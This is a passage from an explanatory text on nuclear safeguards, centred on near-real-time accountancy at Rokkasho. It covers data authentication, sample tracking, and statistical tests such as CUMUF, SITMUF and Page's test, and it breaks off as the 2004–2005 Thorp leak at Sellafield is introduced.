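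Rokkasho's sampling system makes this harder because the operator runs it on a schedule that the inspectors supply in advance. Withholding the results doesn't help much if the operator knows which tanks the inspectors will sample, since it could falsify figures only for the other tanks.

### Following a reading from the tank to the inspector

Inspectors also need authentication, which is assurance that data come from the stated instrument and that nobody has altered them. In a tank measurement, a gauge converts the pressure in a dip tube to an electrical signal, which travels by cable to a cabinet and then to the inspectors' computer. Somebody could interfere at any of these points, so protecting the computer file isn't enough.

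Inspectors have their own gauges on Rokkasho's 12 most important tanks, so they don't have to rely on the operator's gauges there, but their gauges are still connected to the plant's dip tubes. If somebody changed the pressure in a tube, even a genuine gauge would send a wrong reading. For the two accountability tanks, inspectors can watch for this through the airflow measurements, and they can connect a portable pressure gauge to check the installed one.

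The other 80 vessels are more vulnerable, because if the operator's sensor is wrong, both sides get the same wrong reading. But because the signal is split, the two copies will differ if the operator edits its own afterwards.

To protect the equipment itself, technicians can put the electronics in a tamper-indicating enclosure, which shows whether anybody has opened it, and run the cables through protective conduit. Seals, cameras and sensors for motion, heat or radiation can reveal an intruder. Inspectors can also test the cables, using a reflectometer for optical fiber. The reflectometer sends a pulse of light along the fiber and detects reflections from a break or an unexpected connection.

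Digital signatures protect the data after that. The inspectors' equipment uses a secret key to calculate a signature from each set of readings. If somebody changes a reading, the signature no longer matches, and without the key they can't make a new one. Ehinger and Johnson list one method called "sign and forward", in which the equipment signs the data before passing them on. Encryption keeps other people from reading the data. The system can also delay the operator's and the state's access to shared data, which helps enforce the rule about declaring first.

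A signature can't show that the original measurement was right. If somebody feeds false pressure into a gauge, the equipment will sign the false reading. Inspectors therefore compare readings that ought to agree, especially those from neighboring tanks. To hide a transfer, an operator would have to falsify the level in the tank that lost solution, the level in the tank that gained it, and perhaps the levels in tanks further along the process. This is much harder if one of those tanks is among the 12 with independent gauges.

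Inspectors relied on the same idea at WAK, the small reprocessing plant in Karlsruhe, long before such software existed. They copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The data came from the operator and had no authentication, but Ehinger and Johnson think falsifying several charts consistently would have taken great effort. Modern digital controls may have weakened this protection, since one program could alter many signals at once.

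### Keeping track of a sample

Tank readings don't show how much plutonium is in the solution, so inspectors still need samples. At Rokkasho, these go through the operator's equipment, so the IAEA added its own tracking system. A machine feeds the inspectors' empty vials into the pneumatic pipes. Detectors that the inspectors own and control record each vial on its way to the sampling bench and back to the on-site laboratory, and time each part of the journey. An unexplained delay might reveal that somebody had intercepted a vial. The system also checks that the sample comes from the right tank, and that the sampling points are still connected to the benches shown in the design.

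Tracking has to begin while the vial is empty, because if somebody had already put a little plutonium in it, the laboratory would accurately measure a liquid that differed from the one drawn from the tank. Even tracking doesn't guarantee that the sample represents the tank. Johnson and Ehinger want future designers to look again at both opportunities for tampering and evaporation during sampling, which would concentrate the remaining solution.

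The on-site laboratory makes tampering less likely because the samples never leave the site. Inspectors can also analyze larger amounts than the small dried portions that would go to Seibersdorf, and they can return the waste to the plant's process. JNFL has less paperwork, fewer samples to prepare for transport and less responsibility if something goes wrong.

But the IAEA shares the laboratory with the Japanese authorities, and safeguards have to work even if the state itself diverts material. Ehinger and Johnson therefore say that each party must be able to reach its own conclusions. This requires an unbroken record of the samples and analyses, control of the instruments and software, and rules about when the state may see the data. The IAEA also shares most of the monitoring equipment with the state, which raises the same concern.

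### Shared or separate instruments

The case for sharing instruments with the operator is largely practical. A plant like Rokkasho needs dozens of monitoring systems, and Johnson and Ehinger say the full cost is more than the IAEA can afford. Room for equipment behind the shielding is also limited, as is access to it. LASCAR, the forum that planned safeguards for large plants, preferred independent instruments in principle but accepted that sharing would sometimes be unavoidable, and made proper authentication a condition of it.

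JNFL and the IAEA didn't meet that condition at the start. Most of the systems were originally designed with little or no authentication, and adding it later raised their cost significantly. The IAEA had intended to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but dropped the plan because it couldn't justify the cost of authenticating the instrument. Inspectors now check a random selection of the drums with their own gamma-ray equipment.

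After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended in 2009 that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have separate instruments wherever possible. They thought it might even have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment, because authentication would have cost less. In 2010 they wrote more cautiously that separate instruments "may be a better choice when possible". In both reports they accept that a crowded plant will always need some shared instruments, and say that outside experts should test every system for vulnerabilities, including those that only the IAEA uses.

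Separate instruments also have a statistical advantage, because D is useful for comparing two independent measurements. At Rokkasho, the operator, the state and the IAEA share the neutron detectors on the glove boxes. If the operator bases its declaration on those detectors and inspectors use the same ones to check it, D will be close to zero even if the calibration is badly wrong. Authentication would prove only that both sides had received the same genuine data, not that the data were accurate. The hulls allow a better comparison because the operator and the inspectors measure them with separate instruments and different methods, so an error in one measurement is less likely to appear in the other.

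Rokkasho's mix of independent and shared instruments seems a sensible compromise for the tanks. The independent instruments, which are the most trustworthy, are where an error would matter most, and inspectors can use them to test the shared ones nearby.

### Protecting commercial secrets

Independent checks give inspectors a lot of information about the plant, some of which the operator would rather keep from competitors. Some design details could also help another country build its own reprocessing plant. At Tokai, the IAEA had trouble getting information about the process because the operator often considered it proprietary.

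At Rokkasho, the most sensitive design papers can stay at the plant in a controlled area, under both an IAEA seal and a state seal, so neither side can open it unnoticed. Inspectors can often confirm a secret design feature indirectly, by watching tests or checking the equipment around it. The IAEA has confidentiality rules for the information it receives, and Ehinger and Johnson advise designers to build confidentiality protections into the inspectors' data system from the beginning.

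A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out without seeing everything in between. In states that have accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the state can request "managed access" to protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, for example by asking to cover a piece of equipment. The restrictions must still allow the IAEA to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity at the site.

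Secrecy causes the most difficulty for NRTA in the extraction process. Measuring the flows around a step that is closed to inspectors works well if the step holds little plutonium or if the operator can empty it for each inventory. An extraction column in a running plant meets neither condition. If inspectors can't see enough process information to repeat the operator's estimate of what is in the column, they have to accept that estimate, and an operator that had taken plutonium could declare that it was still there.

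## How do the statistical tests decide that material may be missing?

Even after inspectors have checked and accepted the operator's figures, about half of all balances will show an apparent loss, because measurement errors push MUF above zero as often as below it. Inspectors use statistical tests to pick out the losses that measurement error can't easily explain. An alarm means the figures would be unusual if nobody had taken any plutonium, but it doesn't show that anyone has.

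### Testing a single balance

The test works the same way as for the yearly balance. Inspectors assume that nothing is missing (the null hypothesis) and reject that assumption if MUF exceeds a threshold.

The example plant's ten-day balance has a σMUF of 6.3 kg, from the errors worked out earlier. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 1.645 times that, or 10.4 kg. If somebody takes 8 kg during the ten days, the chance of an alarm is 35%. Inspectors can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but then they miss more real losses:

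| Threshold | False-alarm probability | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 10.4 kg (1.645σ) | 5% | 35% |
| 12.6 kg (2σ) | 2.3% | 23% |
| 19.0 kg (3σ) | 0.1% | 4% |

Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, put the usual threshold at two to three standard deviations. The probabilities associated with this threshold assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. That is reasonable because a material balance adds up many separate measurements, and the sum of many errors tends toward a normal distribution even if the individual errors don't follow one.

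The example plant closes 20 balances a year, so inspectors have 20 chances to raise a false alarm. If the balances were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate for each would give a 64% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, inspectors would have to reduce the rate for each balance to 0.26%. The threshold would then be 2.8 standard deviations, or 17.7 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would fall to 6%.

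Testing each balance separately also wastes information. Ten apparent losses of 9 kg in a row would be far more suspicious than one, but none of them would exceed even the 10.4 kg threshold. To use the whole sequence, inspectors need to know how the errors in different balances are related.

### How the errors are linked

Each inventory measurement closes one balance and opens the next, so an error in it shifts the two MUFs in opposite directions. If the operator measures the inventory 2 kg too low, the first MUF is 2 kg too high and the second is 2 kg too low. Systematic errors in measuring the flow shift successive MUFs in the same direction. If the calibration of the input tank makes receipts look 1% too large, every balance shows an extra apparent loss until the operator recalibrates the tank.

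Statisticians describe such links by the covariance, which is positive if two errors tend to go in the same direction and negative if they tend to go in opposite directions. Burr and Hamada, in *Bayesian Updating of Material Balances Covariance Matrices Using Training Data*, give formulas for several kinds of plant. For one that runs without a clean-out or recalibration during the sequence, they are:

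$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{variance of one balance} &= 2\sigma_{I}^2 + \sigma_{T,\text{ran}}^2 + \sigma_{T,\text{sys}}^2 \\
\text{covariance of neighbors} &= -\sigma_{I}^2 + \sigma_{T,\text{sys}}^2 \\
\text{covariance of other pairs} &= \sigma_{T,\text{sys}}^2
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma_I$ is the random error of one inventory, and $\sigma_{T,\text{ran}}$ and $\sigma_{T,\text{sys}}$ are the random and systematic errors of the transfers in and out. In the example plant these are 2, 4 and 4 kg. The variance of each balance is therefore 8 + 16 + 16 = 40, the covariance of neighbors is −4 + 16 = 12, and the covariance of balances further apart is 16. For three balances, the covariance matrix is

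$$
\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 40 & 12 & 16 \\ 12 & 40 & 12 \\ 16 & 12 & 40 \end{pmatrix}
$$

Dividing the covariances by 40 gives correlations of 0.3 between neighboring balances and 0.4 between the others. The relative size of the two effects depends on how long each period is. If the example plant closed a balance every day, only 40 kg would flow through in each period, so the systematic error would shrink to 0.4 kg while the inventory error stayed at 2 kg. The covariance of neighboring balances would be −4 + 0.16, or about −3.8, so an apparent loss in one balance would tend to be followed by an apparent gain in the next. *PROSA* (Beedgen and Sieking, 1987), the manual for a computer program that analyzes NRTA data, gives a correlation of −0.50 between neighboring daily balances at a model plant.

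Material balances from before and after a recalibration no longer share the systematic error of the transfers, but consecutive balances still share an inventory, so they remain partly correlated.

### Adding up the losses

Say that the first three balances at the example plant show apparent losses of 5, 9 and 14 kg. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up. The running total is the cumulative MUF, or CUMUF:

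$$
\text{CUMUF}_i = \text{MUF}_1 + \text{MUF}_2 + \dots + \text{MUF}_i
$$

After three balances, the apparent loss totals 28 kg. The variance of this total is 200 kg², the sum of all nine entries in the covariance matrix, so its standard deviation is 14.1 kg. The apparent loss is about two standard deviations above zero. If inspectors ignored the covariances, they would get a standard deviation of only 11.0 kg and think the loss more unusual than it is.

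The inventories in the middle cancel out of the sum, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first opening inventory, the last closing inventory and the transfers remain. After $n$ balances, the variance is

$$
\sigma_{\text{CUMUF}}^2 = 8 + 16n + 16n^2
$$

The last term comes from the systematic error, which is the same in every balance, so its total grows in proportion to the number of balances. After 20 balances the standard deviation is 82 kg, close to the 80 kg of the example plant's yearly balance. Adding up frequent balances therefore doesn't remove the systematic error that made the yearly balance insensitive.

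CUMUF has the advantage of estimating the size of a loss as well as testing for one. With a standard deviation of 14.1 kg, the 90% confidence interval around an estimate of 28 kg runs from about 5 to 51 kg, or from less than one significant quantity to more than six.

### Removing what earlier balances could predict

Because the balances are correlated, inspectors can also partly predict each one from those before it and measure how far the result differs from the prediction. The first balance showed an apparent loss of 5 kg. With a correlation of 0.3, the best prediction for the second is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 kg, since the first loss may partly reflect a calibration error that is still there. The second MUF was 9 kg, so 7.5 kg of it was unexpected.

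The first two balances together predict 3.5 kg for the third. The actual figure was 14 kg, so the unexpected part is 10.5 kg. Dividing each unexpected part by its standard deviation puts all the balances on the same scale. The result is called SITMUF, the standardized independent transformed MUF. If nothing is missing and the assumed errors are right, each SITMUF value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and is independent of the others.

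In practice a computer does this with a Cholesky decomposition, which splits the covariance matrix into a triangular matrix and its mirror image:

$$
\Sigma = C\,C^{T}, \qquad
C = \begin{pmatrix} 6.32 & 0 & 0 \\ 1.90 & 6.03 & 0 \\ 2.53 & 1.19 & 5.67 \end{pmatrix}
$$

One can think of $C$ as a recipe for producing correlated balances from independent random numbers. The computer runs the recipe backwards and recovers the independent numbers from the balances:

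$$
y = C^{-1}\,\text{MUF}
$$

There is no need to invert the matrix by hand, because each row of $C$ involves only the current balance and earlier ones. The values follow one at a time:

$$
\begin{aligned}
5 &= 6.32\,y_1 & &\Rightarrow\; y_1 = 0.79 \\
9 &= 1.90\,y_1 + 6.03\,y_2 & &\Rightarrow\; y_2 = 1.24 \\
14 &= 2.53\,y_1 + 1.19\,y_2 + 5.67\,y_3 & &\Rightarrow\; y_3 = 1.85
\end{aligned}
$$

The third balance on its own is 2.2 standard deviations above zero, but its SITMUF value is only 1.85 because the earlier losses made another loss more likely.

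The idea is older than NRTA. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material in a Sequence*, trace it to K. B. Stewart, who in 1958 was looking for a better estimate of the opening inventory. Stewart reasoned that at the end of a period there are two estimates of what is in the plant, the book inventory and the measured inventory, and that discarding the book figure wastes information. He therefore used a weighted average of the two as the next opening inventory, with more weight on the more precise estimate.

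In the worked balance from the example plant, the book inventory was 204 kg and the operator found 201 kg. If the errors were purely random, the book figure would have a variance of 20 and the measured one a variance of 4, so Stewart's average would give the book figure one-sixth of the weight and the next balance would open at 201.5 kg. This adjustment also makes successive balances independent when errors are purely random, but not when systematic errors persist from one period to the next, so inspectors need the full covariance matrix.

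According to Sandia National Laboratories, the calculation was difficult until the statistician Picard showed that it could be done with the Cholesky decomposition. Sandia's software repeats the calculation with a larger matrix each time a new balance arrives, as an inspector would have to. In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues describe simulations of a large MOX plant at Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center. They expect the unexplained part of each balance to be a relatively sensitive indicator of a loss, because the transformation removes unknown bias.

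### Page's test

Inspectors could compare each SITMUF value with a threshold, but they would again be testing the balances one by one. Page's test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, adds them up in a way that forgets old gains:

$$
P_i = \max(P_{i-1} + y_i - k,\; 0), \qquad P_0 = 0
$$

The inspectors subtract a fixed allowance $k$ from each new SITMUF value $y_i$ and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. They raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

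With $k$ = 0.5, the three example balances give

$$
\begin{aligned}
P_1 &= 0 + 0.79 - 0.5 = 0.29 \\
P_2 &= 0.29 + 1.24 - 0.5 = 1.03 \\
P_3 &= 1.03 + 1.85 - 0.5 = 2.39
\end{aligned}
$$

where the last two figures come from unrounded values.

Resetting the total to zero matters most when a loss begins late. If random errors have produced apparent gains for several months, CUMUF might stand at −40 kg, and removing 40 kg of material would only bring it back to zero. Page's statistic would be at or near zero when the loss began, so it could start to rise at once.

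The allowance $k$ keeps the total from drifting upward when nothing is missing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* recommends setting $k$ to half the loss that inspectors want to detect, measured in standard deviations of the balance. A $k$ of 0.5 therefore suits a loss of one standard deviation per balance, about 6 kg at the example plant. A smaller $k$ is better for small, prolonged losses, and a larger one for abrupt losses. With $k$ = 1.5, the first two balances in the example would leave the total at zero and the third would raise it only to 0.35. Inspectors can run two versions of the test at once, one for each kind of loss.

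### Setting thresholds for a whole year

For SITMUF values, the yearly threshold is easy to calculate. They are independent, so if each has a false-alarm probability of $\alpha_1$, the probability over $n$ balances is

$$
\alpha = 1 - (1 - \alpha_1)^n
$$

With $\alpha$ = 5% and $n$ = 20, each balance is allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.26%, and the threshold is 2.80. The calculation is harder for the other tests because their successive values overlap. Beedgen and Sieking's program finds their thresholds by simulation. It uses the plant's covariance matrix to generate a large number of sequences in which nothing is missing, and counts how many would raise an alarm. It then sets the threshold to give the false-alarm rate the user chose. With 1,000 simulated sequences, the estimate of a 5% rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so a careful analyst would run more.

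For CUMUF, the program sets the threshold at each balance by multiplying the standard deviation by the same factor, so the threshold in kilograms rises through the year as the uncertainty grows. Each running total contains all the earlier balances, so 20 CUMUF tests are much less likely to produce a false alarm than 20 independent tests with the same factor. A smaller factor is therefore enough. For the example plant, it is a little over 2, compared with 2.8 for independent values.

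Page's test on SITMUF is more convenient because the threshold depends only on the number of balances, the chosen false-alarm rate and $k$, not on the particular plant. For 20 balances and $k$ = 0.5, the threshold is roughly 4.

The three balances can now be tested properly. The table compares the thresholds for a single look at the third balance with those for a whole year, both at a 5% false-alarm rate:

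| Test | Value after three balances | Threshold for one look | Threshold for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single balance | 14 kg | 10.4 kg | about 17 kg |
| CUMUF | 28 kg | 23.3 kg | about 29 kg |
| Single SITMUF value | 1.85 | 1.645 | 2.80 |
| Page's test, *k* = 0.5 | 2.39 | not used | about 4 |

None of the tests raises an alarm at the yearly thresholds, although CUMUF comes close. If the thresholds were set for a single balance instead of all 20 in the year, any of the first three tests would raise an alarm on the third balance. If the next two SITMUF values were also 1.85, Page's statistic would reach 3.74 on the fourth balance and 5.09 on the fifth, where it would raise an alarm.

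The tests also differ in when inspectors can conclude that nothing is missing. In what Avenhaus and colleagues call the truncated sequential CUMUF test, inspectors can raise an alarm after any balance but can reach that conclusion only after the last one. Quality-control engineers often let such tests run indefinitely. A false alarm is then almost certain eventually, so they set the threshold by the average time between false alarms. This approach suits safeguards less well, because the authority has to state its conclusions at regular intervals.

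Each test adds its own false alarms, so inspectors can't run every available test at full sensitivity instead of choosing one. To use two tests and keep the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, they can allow each test 2.5%. This works even if the tests are correlated, but it raises both thresholds.

### Which losses each test suits

A test on single balances suits an abrupt loss because all the missing plutonium appears in one MUF. A running total also includes the errors of all the other balances, which make the same loss harder to detect. Testing a single SITMUF value can be more sensitive still, because the computer has removed the part of the error that could be predicted from earlier balances.

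CUMUF suits a steady loss that begins with the first balance and never stops, and there is also a strong theoretical argument for using it. If inspectors knew how a loss was spread over time, they could give each balance the best possible weight. But they don't know, and a diverter could choose the pattern that is hardest to detect. Avenhaus and colleagues show that the best defense against such a diverter is to test the total for the whole period and ignore the balances in between. In the three-balance example, a loss of 28 kg would be hardest to detect if it were split almost equally, into 9.5, 9.0 and 9.5 kg.

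This result is awkward for NRTA because it favors a single test at the end of the year, when the plutonium could be long gone. To get an early warning, inspectors must accept a somewhat lower chance of detecting the most carefully spread loss. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a paper from a German reprocessing company, starts from the same conflict, that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. The choice therefore depends on which losses worry inspectors most.

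Page's test is a compromise that Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015), in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data*, describe as the best choice if a loss begins at an unknown time, continues at a constant rate for a while and then stops. They say transforming the balances complicates this claim slightly, but they consider Page's test on SITMUF arguably the most versatile option. An earlier Los Alamos comparison by Markin and Shipley (1982), *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, also included the sequential probability ratio test, in which the inspector collects data until the data clearly favor one hypothesis. Markin and Shipley looked separately for the best procedures for detecting uniform losses and abrupt losses.

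The complication is serious if somebody takes the same amount in every period from the start, because a steady loss looks just like a systematic error. The SITMUF calculation subtracts what the earlier balances predict, and that prediction comes to include more of the loss. Suppose somebody takes 8 kg from the example plant in each ten-day period. The first four SITMUF values would be, on average, 1.26, 0.93, 0.65 and 0.49. The fourth is already slightly below the allowance of 0.5, so Page's statistic would stop rising unless random errors pushed it up. CUMUF would keep growing and reach an average of 160 kg after 20 balances, though its standard deviation would by then be 82 kg.

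A loss is easier to detect if the plant has been running for some time before it begins. The earlier balances then provide a fairly good estimate of the systematic error, and a sudden change stands out against it. A diverter who understood this would prefer to start right after a recalibration.

Transforming the balances can also make a loss look like a gain. If somebody takes 20 kg in the first period and nothing afterwards, the calculation predicts another apparent loss of 6 kg in the second. Because that loss doesn't appear, the second SITMUF value averages about −1. Avenhaus and colleagues, and later Beedgen and Sieking, therefore used two-sided tests, which raise an alarm when a transformed balance is unusually low as well as when it is unusually high.

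Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that no single test was best for every loss pattern, and proposed combining one based on the cumulative sum with one based on the transformed balances. That seems sensible, since the cumulative sum works best for a constant loss, which the transformed balances tend to hide. Beedgen and Sieking's program included the CUMUF test, Page's test and a "power-one" test, which adds up standardized balances and would eventually detect any constant loss if testing continued forever.

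### If the assumed errors are wrong

All these tests depend on the covariance matrix, which the inspectors have to estimate. For CUMUF, they need it only to set the threshold. For SITMUF, they also use it to calculate the values, so an error in the estimate affects the test more.

The example balances show how much. Suppose the inspectors overlooked the systematic error in the transfers and assumed that it was zero. The three losses would then look like three separate surprises instead of the possible result of one bad calibration. If the inspectors instead assumed that the systematic error was 8 kg, twice its true size, the same losses would look fairly ordinary:

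| Assumed systematic error | Page's statistic after three balances | Alarm at a threshold of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 4.80 | Yes |
| 4 kg (correct) | 2.39 | No |
| 8 kg | 1.26 | No |

Burr and Hamada studied smaller mistakes by simulating a plant that closes 12 balances a year and recalibrates its instruments annually. They set the threshold of Page's test for a yearly false-alarm rate of 5%, then assumed that each error size was known only to within 10% (one standard deviation). In 95% of cases, the real false-alarm rate was between 2% and 28%. They also simulated a loss of 0.8 standard deviations in each of five consecutive periods. The detection probability was 32% with the correct covariance matrix, but it ranged from 9% to 88% when the error sizes were uncertain.

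Reducing the uncertainty from 10% to 8% narrowed these ranges to 2–9% for false alarms and 29–34% for detection. This improvement is surprisingly large for such a small change, so the exact ranges may not apply to other plants. The direction of the effect is clear enough, though, because the calculation inverts the covariance matrix, and inversion can magnify small errors in the matrix.

The information needed to correct the matrix has to come mainly from direct studies of the instruments, such as repeated measurements of known standards, rather than from the balances themselves. Burr and Hamada tried to improve the estimates with past balances from periods when nobody had removed anything. This worked well for the random inventory error, since every balance provides new information about it. It helped little with systematic errors, even after 20 calibration periods, because each calibration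 provides only one new example of them. Twenty periods would take 20 years if the operator recalibrated once a year.

### What happens after an alarm

An alarm should start an investigation. In 1985 Avenhaus and colleagues wrote that inspectors follow up an alarm before making a final statement, but had no generally accepted procedure for doing so. It makes sense to begin with the explanations that are easiest to check.

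Inspectors would first recheck the data. Somebody may have copied a figure wrongly, used an old calibration or assigned a batch to the wrong period. In *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, a paper from the British company that ran the Sellafield reprocessing site, Jones lists a much higher chance of catching gross accounting errors among the advantages of NRTA over conventional accountancy. Finding such mistakes quickly helps the operator even if nobody tries to steal anything.

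If the records are correct, the next step is to measure again. A laboratory can repeat an analysis if it has kept part of the sample, and inspectors can take a new sample if the solution is still in the tank. This is one reason the Karlsruhe specialists wanted results before the solution moved on. Suppose a new analysis shows that the closing inventory of the third balance was measured 6 kg too low. The third MUF falls from 14 to 8 kg, CUMUF falls to 22 kg and Page's statistic drops from 2.39 to 1.33. The operator must also correct the opening inventory of the fourth balance, or the same 6 kg will appear there as a gain.

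Even if the original solution has gone, the next balance can help distinguish a measurement error from a removal. An error in one closing inventory reverses itself in the following MUF, so CUMUF returns to its earlier level, but it stays raised if somebody has removed plutonium. However, waiting for another balance takes ten days, a large part of the one-month timeliness goal for separated plutonium.

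If new measurements don't explain the loss, inspectors have to look for its source. Burr and colleagues say that frequent balances and solution monitoring make alarms easier to resolve. The tank records might show that volume was lost during a transfer, or that the instruments in one tank had drifted. Inspectors can also compare the balances of different parts of the plant, check seals and camera images, and examine how the operator estimated the unmeasured inventory.

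To check a suspicion that plutonium has built up in the equipment, the operator may have to stop the plant and clean it out. This is the most convincing check but also the most expensive, and the operator may resist it, as PNC did over the glove boxes at Tokai.

Inspectors should draw a conclusion only after these checks, and they need evidence for an innocent explanation as well as for a guilty one, because an operator that had removed plutonium could also blame a bad calibration or crud in a column. To test the calibration explanation, inspectors can have the tank recalibrated and see whether the correction is as large as the loss. If crud is the cause, the missing plutonium should turn up in the clean-out.

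## How large a diversion could near-real-time accountancy detect?

At the example plant, inspectors would probably notice if 21 kg of plutonium disappeared within ten days. If it disappeared gradually over a year, the loss would have to reach about 270 kg for them to have the same chance of noticing.

The 21 kg figure is slightly optimistic, because it allows about one false alarm a year. If inspectors accept only a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, an abrupt loss has to reach about 27 kg for a 95% chance of detection. Testing SITMUF values lets them detect smaller losses late in the year, down to about 22 kg for the 20th balance.

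The 270 kg figure comes from the running total. After 20 balances its standard deviation is 82 kg, and 3.29 times that is 270 kg, or about 34 significant quantities. The yearly balance had a detectable loss of 263 kg, so against somebody this patient, closing 20 balances is no better than closing one. Smaller losses are correspondingly harder to detect:

| Plutonium taken over the year | Chance of an alarm at the end of the year |
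|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 40 kg | 12% |
| 80 kg | 25% |
| 135 kg | 50% |
| 270 kg | 95% |

Systematic error in measuring the flow accounts for 95% of the variance of the running total, so measuring inventories more accurately would hardly change the table. But recalibrating the instruments four times a year would lower the detectable loss to about 144 kg, if each calibration had a new and independent error. Recalibrating for every balance would lower it to about 84 kg, which is still more than ten significant quantities. Even that figure is optimistic, because technicians who use the same reference standards each time may repeat part of the old error.

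### Why more balances don't stop a patient diverter

Avenhaus and Jaech proved in their 1981 paper, *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*, that no other test of the same balances could guarantee a better result. Avenhaus and colleagues restated the proof in 1985. The proof treats the problem as a contest between a diverter and the inspectors. The diverter wants to take a total of $M$ kilograms over the year and can divide it among the balance periods in whatever way makes an alarm least likely. The inspectors choose the test that makes an alarm most likely, given a fixed false-alarm rate for the year.

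Imagine that the inspectors know the diverter's schedule, a list $m$ of the amounts taken in each period. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem about choosing between two hypotheses, then gives them the best possible test. They weight each balance according to the schedule and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. At a 5% false-alarm rate, their chance of an alarm is

$$
P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\left(\sqrt{m^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,m} - 1.645\right)
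$$

The diverter can't prevent the inspectors from using this test, but can choose the schedule that makes the square root as small as possible:

$$
m_i = M \times \frac{\text{cov}(\text{MUF}_i,\ \text{CUMUF})}{\sigma_{\text{CUMUF}}^2}
$$

Here CUMUF is the total for the whole year. The diverter therefore takes most in the periods whose measurement errors are most closely linked to the error in the total. When the inspectors put this schedule into their best test, every balance gets the same weight. The best test is then simply the sum of the year's MUFs, and the chance of an alarm is

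$$
P(\text{alarm}) = \Phi\left(\frac{M}{\sigma_{\text{CUMUF}}} - 1.645\right)
$$

Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If the inspectors test the sum, the diverter gains nothing by changing the schedule, because the test depends only on the total loss. No other test with the same false-alarm rate gives the inspectors a better chance of detecting the diversion if the diverter keeps to the schedule.

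At the example plant, the diverter's best schedule for taking 270 kg is 13.6 kg in the first and last periods and 13.5 kg in each of the others. This is so close to an even split that the diverter could do about as well by taking the same amount every period, without knowing the plant's measurement errors.

The interim inventories cancel out of the sum, as they did in the running total. They show when material went missing, but that information is useless here because a loss spread this evenly looks the same as a calibration error. The same reasoning applies to dividing a plant into smaller areas, which is why the paper's title refers to space as well as time. A diverter can spread the loss over several areas, and the transfers between them cancel out when inspectors add the areas together.

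The proof assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution with a known covariance matrix and that the operator doesn't falsify its figures. It also assumes that the diverter can keep to the schedule all year without anyone seeing the plutonium leave. Finally, it treats an alarm in December as being as useful as one in January, which ignores early detection, the main reason for using NRTA.

The result also describes the worst case. A diverter who hurries or has to stop halfway is more likely to be detected than the formula suggests, if the inspectors use a suitable test. So NRTA is useful even though it doesn't raise the guaranteed chance of detection. Somebody who wanted 100 kg from the example plant could no longer take it in one week and hope it went unnoticed in the yearly balance. They would have to take it slowly, which would create many more opportunities for a camera or an inspector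 to catch them.

### What happens in simulations

Avenhaus and colleagues also tested how much the recalibration schedule matters. They simulated a model plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year and closes a balance every five working days. One balance had a standard deviation of 4 kg, so it could reveal an abrupt loss of about 13 kg. Over 60 balances, or a year and a half of operation, the standard deviation of the total grew to 154 kg without recalibration. It would have been 20.8 kg if the operator had recalibrated for every balance and systematic errors in the inventories were negligible.

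They then removed 50 kg of plutonium, about six significant quantities, in different ways. The table shows the chance of detecting the loss by the 60th balance with a 5% overall false-alarm rate:

| How the 50 kg disappeared | Best possible test | Running total | Page's test on transformed balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost evenly over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% |
| Evenly over the first 40 periods | over 99% | 12% | over 99% |
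| Evenly over the last 40 periods | over 99% | 6% | over 99% |
| In two blocks of six periods | over 99% | 6–9% | over 99% |

In the top two rows, a diverter who takes 0.83 kg per period for all 60 periods will almost certainly escape detection, while one who takes 1.25 kg per period and stops after 40 will almost certainly be detected, because the apparent losses suddenly shrink. The systematic error in the model never changes, since a calibration error wouldn't disappear by itself, and the random errors are small, so even a modest step stands out.

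Detection may come very late, though. When the loss lasted for the first 40 periods, Page's test raised the alarm at about the 50th balance on average, almost ten periods after the diversion ended and some 250 working days after the first removal. For the two blocks of six periods, the alarm came much sooner, on average two to five balances, or 10 to 25 working days, after the loss began.

An even loss over all 60 periods would have to total about 508 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The best possible test detected a 500 kg loss 94% of the time and the running total detected it 90% of the time, but Page's test on the transformed balances detected it only 26% of the time. Checking the running total after every balance, instead of only at the end, lowered the chance of detection by at most ten percentage points, which seems acceptable in exchange for an earlier warning.

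The figures above 99% are probably too good for a real plant. They depend on inspectors knowing the covariance matrix exactly and on the process inventory staying constant, with no unmeasured losses. Instrument drift or plutonium buildup in a column also produces steps in the balances, so inspectors would have to raise their thresholds to avoid constant false alarms. The low figures for an even loss are less sensitive to these assumptions because they follow from the size of the systematic error.

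### The leak at Thorp

An accident in 2004 and 2005 tested whether people would notice a large loss in practice. The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (Thorp) at Sellafield in England passed dissolved fuel through centrifuges to remove solids, then weighed it in one of two 23,000-liter accountancy tanks, which hung from rods for this purpose. The original design included blocks to stop sideways movement, but the builders left them out. The tanks swayed when machinery stirred their contents, and after 11 years the pipe feeding one of them cracked from metal fatigue. Solution leaked onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell that was too radioactive for anyone to enter.

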